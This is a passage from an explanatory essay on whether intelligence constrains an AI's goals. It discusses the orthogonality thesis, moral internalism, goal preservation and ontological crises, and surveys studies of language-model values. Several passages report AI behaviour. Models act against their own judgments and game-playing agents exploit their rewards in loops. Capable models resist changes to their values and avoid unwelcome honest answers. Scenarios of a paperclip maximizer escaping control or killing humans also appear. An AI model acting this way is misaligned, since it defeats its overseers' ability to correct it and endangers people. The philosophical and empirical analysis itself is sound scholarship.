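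OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap between judgment and action. The study detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same pretrained Llama weights with different later training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

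One of Reblitz-Richardson's results supports Railton more than the others do, because OLMo-3 and Llama acted more in line with their own judgments when they reasoned about the stakes first. But deliberation mostly made OLMo-3 more likely to follow whatever written rule the scenario contained, even where doing so would harm an absent third party. These are small models, and a gap between their judgments and actions does not show that they have final goals, but it does show that the same pretraining can lead to different connections between judging and acting. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning about morality fixes the connection.

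### Moral internalism

Some philosophers think the connection is guaranteed. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motivation to do it. Olle Häggström, one of Miller's co-authors, combined internalism with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and with the assumption that those truths are knowable. If all three hold, a superintelligence would know what is right and have some motivation to do it.

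Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers to show that these premises have real support. Among specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of moral judgment, 65.35 percent accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 41.18 percent toward internalism. Slightly more, 44.80 percent, favoured externalism, which denies that moral judgments necessarily motivate. If the answers to the two questions were independent, about 27 percent of the specialists would hold both realism and internalism (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

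Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can defeat the motivation. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions. Dung sets this aside and argues that even the strong version of internalism gives no protection.

The usual challenge to internalism is the amoralist, someone who can explain why an act is wrong but feels no reluctance to do it. Strong internalists accept that some people talk and behave like this, but deny that they make sincere moral judgments. Perhaps an amoralist who calls killing wrong means only that other people call it wrong. In the same way, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, a conclusion Dung calls "not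 comforting."

Internalism thus limits what counts as a sincere moral judgment, but leaves open what an intelligent machine might do. Pearce's argument is similar, because it limits what counts as understanding. A machine unmoved by suffering would not count as sincerely judging it bad under internalism, or as fully understanding it under Pearce's argument, but the machine may not need to do either to act intelligently.

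### What would a successful objection have to show?

Dung says that critics of the orthogonality thesis must show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires particular final goals. This is the right standard for the weak form of the thesis. To refute the strong form, it would be enough to show that other goals involve extra difficulty.

Dung finds evidence on the other side in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act in ways that score highly on a reward function. Developers can choose almost any reward function, as long as it gives rewards often enough for the system to learn. Some video game agents have learned to collect rewards indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung thinks the reward function determines such a system's final goal and that its skill is a separate matter.

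That is plausible for one game, although a system might also learn goals that differ from its reward. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems with just any reward function. General ability might require rich and varied rewards, and those rewards might also instil certain goals. Even if this were true, it would bear more directly on the likelihood claim than on the weak form, because a system that couldn't be trained on paperclips alone might still be built in some other way.

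### Do more capable models want the same things?

If intelligence pulled minds toward particular goals, more capable AI models might have more similar preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) that best fitted the choices, using

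P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

The researchers compared two models by treating each model's list of utilities as an arrow in a many-dimensional space and measuring the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

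The models' values were less encouraging for Pearce. The preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more averse to coercive power, which Pearce might welcome, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

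These are only stated preferences, because a model that chooses the parrot does not receive one. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. They ranked each model's preferences, and the median correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 across ten types of question and 0.53 across nine sectors of employment. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments, and they strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

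More capable models also made fewer circular choices about questions, but models can each be consistent and still have different preferences. On the job tasks, strong models tended to agree more with other strong models, and weak models with other weak ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that some preferences may emerge with capability, or that the two groups may have been trained differently. They could not test where the preferences came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

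Agreement on values can be much closer than this. Huang and colleagues gave ten leading models, five American and five Chinese, four-way choices based on 3,000 dilemmas people posted on Reddit. They recorded how often each model picked options expressing each of ten basic values. These rates correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the human spread is probably noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered 75,000.

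The models' average also correlated at 0.99 with the human average. Models that learn from huge amounts of human writing could well match people this closely without discovering anything about what is worth wanting. Pearce has a low opinion of ordinary human compassion, so he doesn't expect superintelligence to end up near the human average.

### Shared training as an explanation

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that their models converged because their pretraining data overlapped. Models do converge even on questions with no correct answer for greater intelligence to discover. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to pick one answer from many equally good ones, and for one question 95 percent of the answers were "oak". The most conformist models were heavily post-trained assistants from major companies, while the most divergent had been lightly post-trained or trained to adopt a persona.

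Models can also come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that 18 models and thousands of human readers picked out in 120 web documents. On its measure of agreement, pairs of human readers scored about 0.040, pairs of models from 2024 scored 0.056, and pairs from 2026 scored 0.178. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Newer models are generally more capable, but their developers also use more similar methods and have more AI-written text to train on, so greater capability may not explain the increase in agreement between models.

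The trend did not always appear when researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested three model sizes in each of three families and found no systematic relationship between size and the tendency to endorse such limits. Models in one family usually have similar training, so this comparison removes some of the differences that confound other comparisons, but it covers only one topic and a limited range of sizes.

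Shared training is the better explanation for now, but these studies don't establish it. A good test would train equally capable models on very different data and rewards, then check whether their preferences still converged. Convergence would substantially strengthen the case for Railton's hypothesis, especially if the models converged on concern for suffering when their training didn't encourage it. Convergence among models that have all learned from human writing is mainly evidence about the likelihood claim.

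### A verdict for each meaning of "intelligence"

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal, neither Pearce's argument nor internalism refutes either form of the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximizer can learn whatever it needs to know about pain and morality without caring about them, unless knowing about pain without feeling it turns out to make its predictions worse.

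If "intelligence" means general intelligence, human-like ability across all domains, the weak form of the thesis still survives Railton's argument. The strong form would fail if an AI could not lose its moral concern without losing other abilities. This is a serious possibility, but most of the evidence for it comes from humans. Müller and Cannon add that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, an argument that needs a separate answer.

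If intelligence means full-spectrum superintelligence, and if feeling another's pain brings concern for the sufferer, then both forms of the orthogonality thesis are false, because nothing that intelligent could be indifferent to suffering. But a paperclip maximizer would not need that kind of intelligence to be dangerous, as Pearce's own example of the unfeeling machine shows.

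## Would a mind general enough to be dangerous rethink its goals?

Pearce's unfeeling machine is dangerous because it pursues whatever goal its programmers gave it without evaluating whether the goal is good. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) doubt that such a single-minded machine could be clever enough to escape human control. They accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence but think the danger would have to come from another.

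### Two premises, two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any goal can accompany any level of intelligence.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens human survival.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is about general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means. The argument would then be invalid, because its premises would be about different things. They add that it would still be invalid if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. The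 thesis would hold for that part of the machine's intelligence, but some other part might lead it to change its goal.

To repair the argument, one has to use the same meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can examine their goals and sometimes give them up. Even someone raised to count grains of sand could decide to do something else. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind superior to ours in every domain could not do the same.

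Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could be superintelligent in this sense, but doubt that it could threaten human survival. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already find better moves than any human, and they are harmless because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

### The Go player that would rob a bank

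Müller and Cannon use "frame" for the range of things that count as relevant to a problem. An adult who plays chess with a small child can step outside the frame of the game, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A general, unlike a foot soldier carrying out an order, has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

A game-playing machine becomes dangerous only if it can reason about things outside the game. In a story by Omohundro, a computer with the goal of playing the best possible chess works out that it needs electricity, more computing power and its own survival. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this broadly would stop before considering whether winning matters. In their example of a vastly improved AlphaGo, defenders of the usual argument expect the machine to think of robbing a bank to bribe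 its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to claim that the same machine cannot think that stabbing people hurts them, that it is responsible for its actions, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

But there is a reason for the line. Robbery and murder are on the first list because they might help the machine win. The machine needs a broad view of the world to notice that a power cut would end the game, but it can still rank its options by how often they lead to victory. Even the general who gives up a battle is choosing a better means to the same end. To decide that Go doesn't matter, the machine would need a standard other than winning, like the affection the adult already has for the child.

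A commenter on LessWrong illustrated this with a human player. Suppose you know that everyone around you is an unfeeling character in a simulation, and that all the real people, including your children, will suffer forever unless white wins a game of Go. You would gladly bribe the character playing black and would not care whether white could win more honourably. You could understand every thought on Müller and Cannon's second list and still set nearly all of them aside.

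### Relativism and missing motivation

Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so a machine that reflected on its goals would have nothing to discover. They object that people who warn about AI could then call extinction a risk only by their own standards, and could not discuss it with anyone whose standards differed. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical about objective moral truths yet argues about ethics almost every day.

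The other assumption is that a machine could see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon ask whether such insight is possible without motivation, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. The second question is irrelevant, because a machine that isn't motivated by morality might still be strongly motivated to win at Go. They also say that this assumption would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But defenders of the thesis already accept something close to it, as Dung did in replying to Railton.

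### Judging a goal by the goal

Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. But goal preservation would usually stop it from changing that goal. A paperclip maximizer that considered switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems would still compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce.

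Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and can read the maximizer's goal in its code. It threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer accepts for the sake of paperclips. In the cases where Miller and colleagues expect an AI to rewrite its goal, the AI also does so to serve the goal it already has.

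Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go player. It might mean that the machine cannot consider them, which would be absurd for a superintelligence, or that it will not come to believe them. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. The thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "utility" means games won. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine may well agree with the thought and still go on playing.

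In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Müller said that by another item on the list, about maximizing overall utility, he and Cannon did mean pleasure and pain, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham did. He added that the orthogonality thesis, as they interpret it, implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better. A reader replied that the thesis implies only that the agent need not be moved by that consideration. The reader was right, because Bostrom's thesis doesn't limit what agents can think about.

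Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do change their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that these changes may come from confusion about what we want rather than from our intelligence. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Neither suggestion fully accounts for someone who loses their faith after years of thought and stops wanting to serve God. But such people show only that a general intelligence can revise its final goals, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because the thesis requires only that some general intelligence could keep them.

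Müller conceded that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals are related, and that some goal might have to stay fixed for a mind to judge anything. He also wondered whether their argument tacitly assumed that a machine's reflection would resemble human moral reasoning. He asked people who rely on the idea of instrumental intelligence to explain what it would amount to in the machines developers are building, since a theory of rational choice does not settle that. The request is reasonable, but it bears mainly on the likelihood claim.

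Häggström's reply also has a weakness, which he admits. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not look beyond its narrow goal and recognize a worthier one. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a paperclip maximizer, and that its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". But he was assuming that an intelligent machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

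He would be wrong if moral realism were true, moral truths were knowable, and internalism were strong enough to compel action. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. Even if it held, we might not be safe. If pleasure were the only thing of value, a moral superintelligence might replace human brains with matter that produced more pleasure.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

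The claim that rational agents keep their goals is also disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In an example from a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she still paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and by the second day she has no goal to neglect. A critic replied that her mistake is choosing not to press the button while she still wants a blue wall.

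Another commenter distinguished two kinds of agent. Let s<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time t, V<sub>0</sub> the score that the agent's present goal gives to a state, and V<sub>t</sub> the score that its goal at time t will give. The agent could choose the plan that maximizes the expected value of either

Σ V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) or Σ V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)

where the sum runs over all future times. Say a machine can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days. By the first formula, keeping the goal is worth 1,000 and losing it after a day is worth 100, so the machine protects its goal. By the second, it would do best to adopt a goal that anything satisfies.

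Southan replied that the paper denies only that instrumental rationality by itself requires an agent to keep its goal. It allows that an AI might keep its goal for other reasons. This is a useful correction to Häggström, whose mechanism may depend on how an agent is designed. But defenders of the orthogonality thesis need only one suitable design, and they can choose the first formula.

### What is a paperclip?

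Before this exchange, Totschnig suspected in *Fully autonomous AI* that the usual case for stable goals rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are. He argued that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal as it developed. Jessica Taylor's Obliqueness Thesis (2024) identifies an assumption that could fail. Häggström's maximizer needs a criterion for what counts as a paperclip before it can compare options by how many paperclips they lead to.

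A mind states its goals in terms of its ontology, the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world, and learning can change that ontology. An insect has no concept of a paperclip, a person does, and a superintelligence might describe the world in terms of quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet. People rarely need to decide whether a bent wire is still a paperclip if it is a thousand atoms long or if there is no paper left in the universe, but a machine that plans to fill galaxies with paperclips must, because it will look for the qualifying object that takes the fewest resources to make. Taylor thinks that "paperclip" is most natural as a category at about the human level of intelligence.

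The problem is older than Taylor's essay. An agent might want to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms, as de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined. If it then learns quantum physics, its new picture of the world may contain no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc's proposed remedy is to translate each state in the new ontology into a probability distribution over states in the old one. If φ(o|s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state o, and U is the old utility function, the new one is

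U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the old states. De Blanc's program looks for the translation that makes each ontology best at predicting what happens in the other.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The middle column below gives his result. The last column applies the same translation to an agent that had wanted to stand in the third place from the left.

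| Place in the longer corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over perfectly. The second agent ends up preferring the fourth place to the third, although one could equally say that the agent should stay three places from the left. De Blanc's rule gives an answer, but the original goal doesn't specify that rule. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and hoped that others would improve on it.

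Taylor finds the existing solutions unsatisfying. An old goal carries over easily when a new theory agrees with the old one and adds detail, but Taylor argues that physics has not developed this way. Matching Newton's picture of the world to Einstein's requires some distortion, which she calls a warp. Finding the translation with the least distortion requires choosing how to measure distortion, and she regards that choice as more like a preference than a requirement of rationality.

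### Values that shift without converging

Taylor's middle position, that values shift with intelligence but don't all converge, rules out both Land's view and the strong orthogonality thesis as she understands it. She compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where one can neither ignore the current nor just drift. Häggström allows for a similar middle position. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, he pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. Orthogonality implies that the path could end almost anywhere, and the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that it has only one possible endpoint, but the number of possible endpoints might also be somewhere in between.

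Taylor's other main argument starts from the fact that real agents, unlike ideal ones, don't know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Logical induction, an algorithm from MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities as it computes. For statements that no proof can settle, it still revises its probabilities, but the values they end up at can depend on how it started. So even some beliefs change with more thought without converging on a single answer.

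Taylor extends this to values because an agent's choices don't fully distinguish its beliefs from its values. Suppose one agent thinks two possible worlds are equally likely but cares twice as much about what happens in the first. Another cares equally about both but thinks the first is twice as likely. Each weights a world by its probability times how much the agent cares about it, so both give the first world twice the weight of the second and make the same choices. If beliefs of this sort drift as a mind thinks, something that works like a value drifts too. Taylor knows of no good way to divide a realistic agent into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed.

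A reader objected that if a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the difficulty lies in the goal itself, which the strong form already allows for. The objection seems sound, because an agent that wanted paperclips only for the aliens' money would face the same uncertainty. More generally, researchers have not found a clean division between beliefs and values, but that does not show that no mind could have one.

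Wei Dai, who had written about ontological crises in humans, thought Taylor's view was closer in practice to Yudkowsky's than to Land's. He argued that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those are acceptable to us, getting their values right is as important as ever. Taylor thinks we have less influence than that implies, and that any human values that reach the far future will be translations that differ from the originals. Dai also hoped for a general method of moving from any ontology to another, and considered Taylor's dissatisfaction with existing methods very weak evidence that none exists. This criticism is fair, since few people have worked on the problem.

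### Which form does each argument threaten?

Müller and Cannon's argument refutes neither form of the thesis. They accept it for instrumental intelligence, which need not be confined to a board game. A machine that could plan well in every domain, and judged each plan by the number of paperclips, would be general enough to escape human control. They concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage, perhaps cause a catastrophe. Both forms would be false for general intelligence if it necessarily included a disposition to replace bad goals with good ones, but this would take something like Häggström's Tall Order, not just the ability to reflect.

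Taylor's argument does not refute the weak form of the thesis. A commenter pointed out that a goal stated from the start in an ontology that closely matches reality would need little translation. Taylor herself argues against Land because something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible to her. She suggests that a few goals might be incompatible with any realistic ontology, but a goal such as pleasing ghosts is better classed with the impossible goals that the thesis already excludes.

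The strong form is more vulnerable. If goals stated in a mind's own advanced concepts take fewer bits to specify than goals about paperclips, Taylor's description-length equation fails. Yudkowsky's version is harder to refute. A maximizer that values paperclips for their own sake has to decide what counts as a paperclip, while one paid by aliens to make them has to find out what the aliens will accept, and it isn't obvious that deciding is harder. The unpaid maximizer could also keep a fixed set of specifications, which would take up a smaller share of its mind as it grew. Yudkowsky's version would fail if applying those specifications to each new ontology kept using a substantial share of the mind's resources, or if the maximizer had to avoid useful discoveries to protect its idea of a paperclip. Taylor gives reasons to take these possibilities seriously but doesn't estimate how much they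 would hinder the maximizer.
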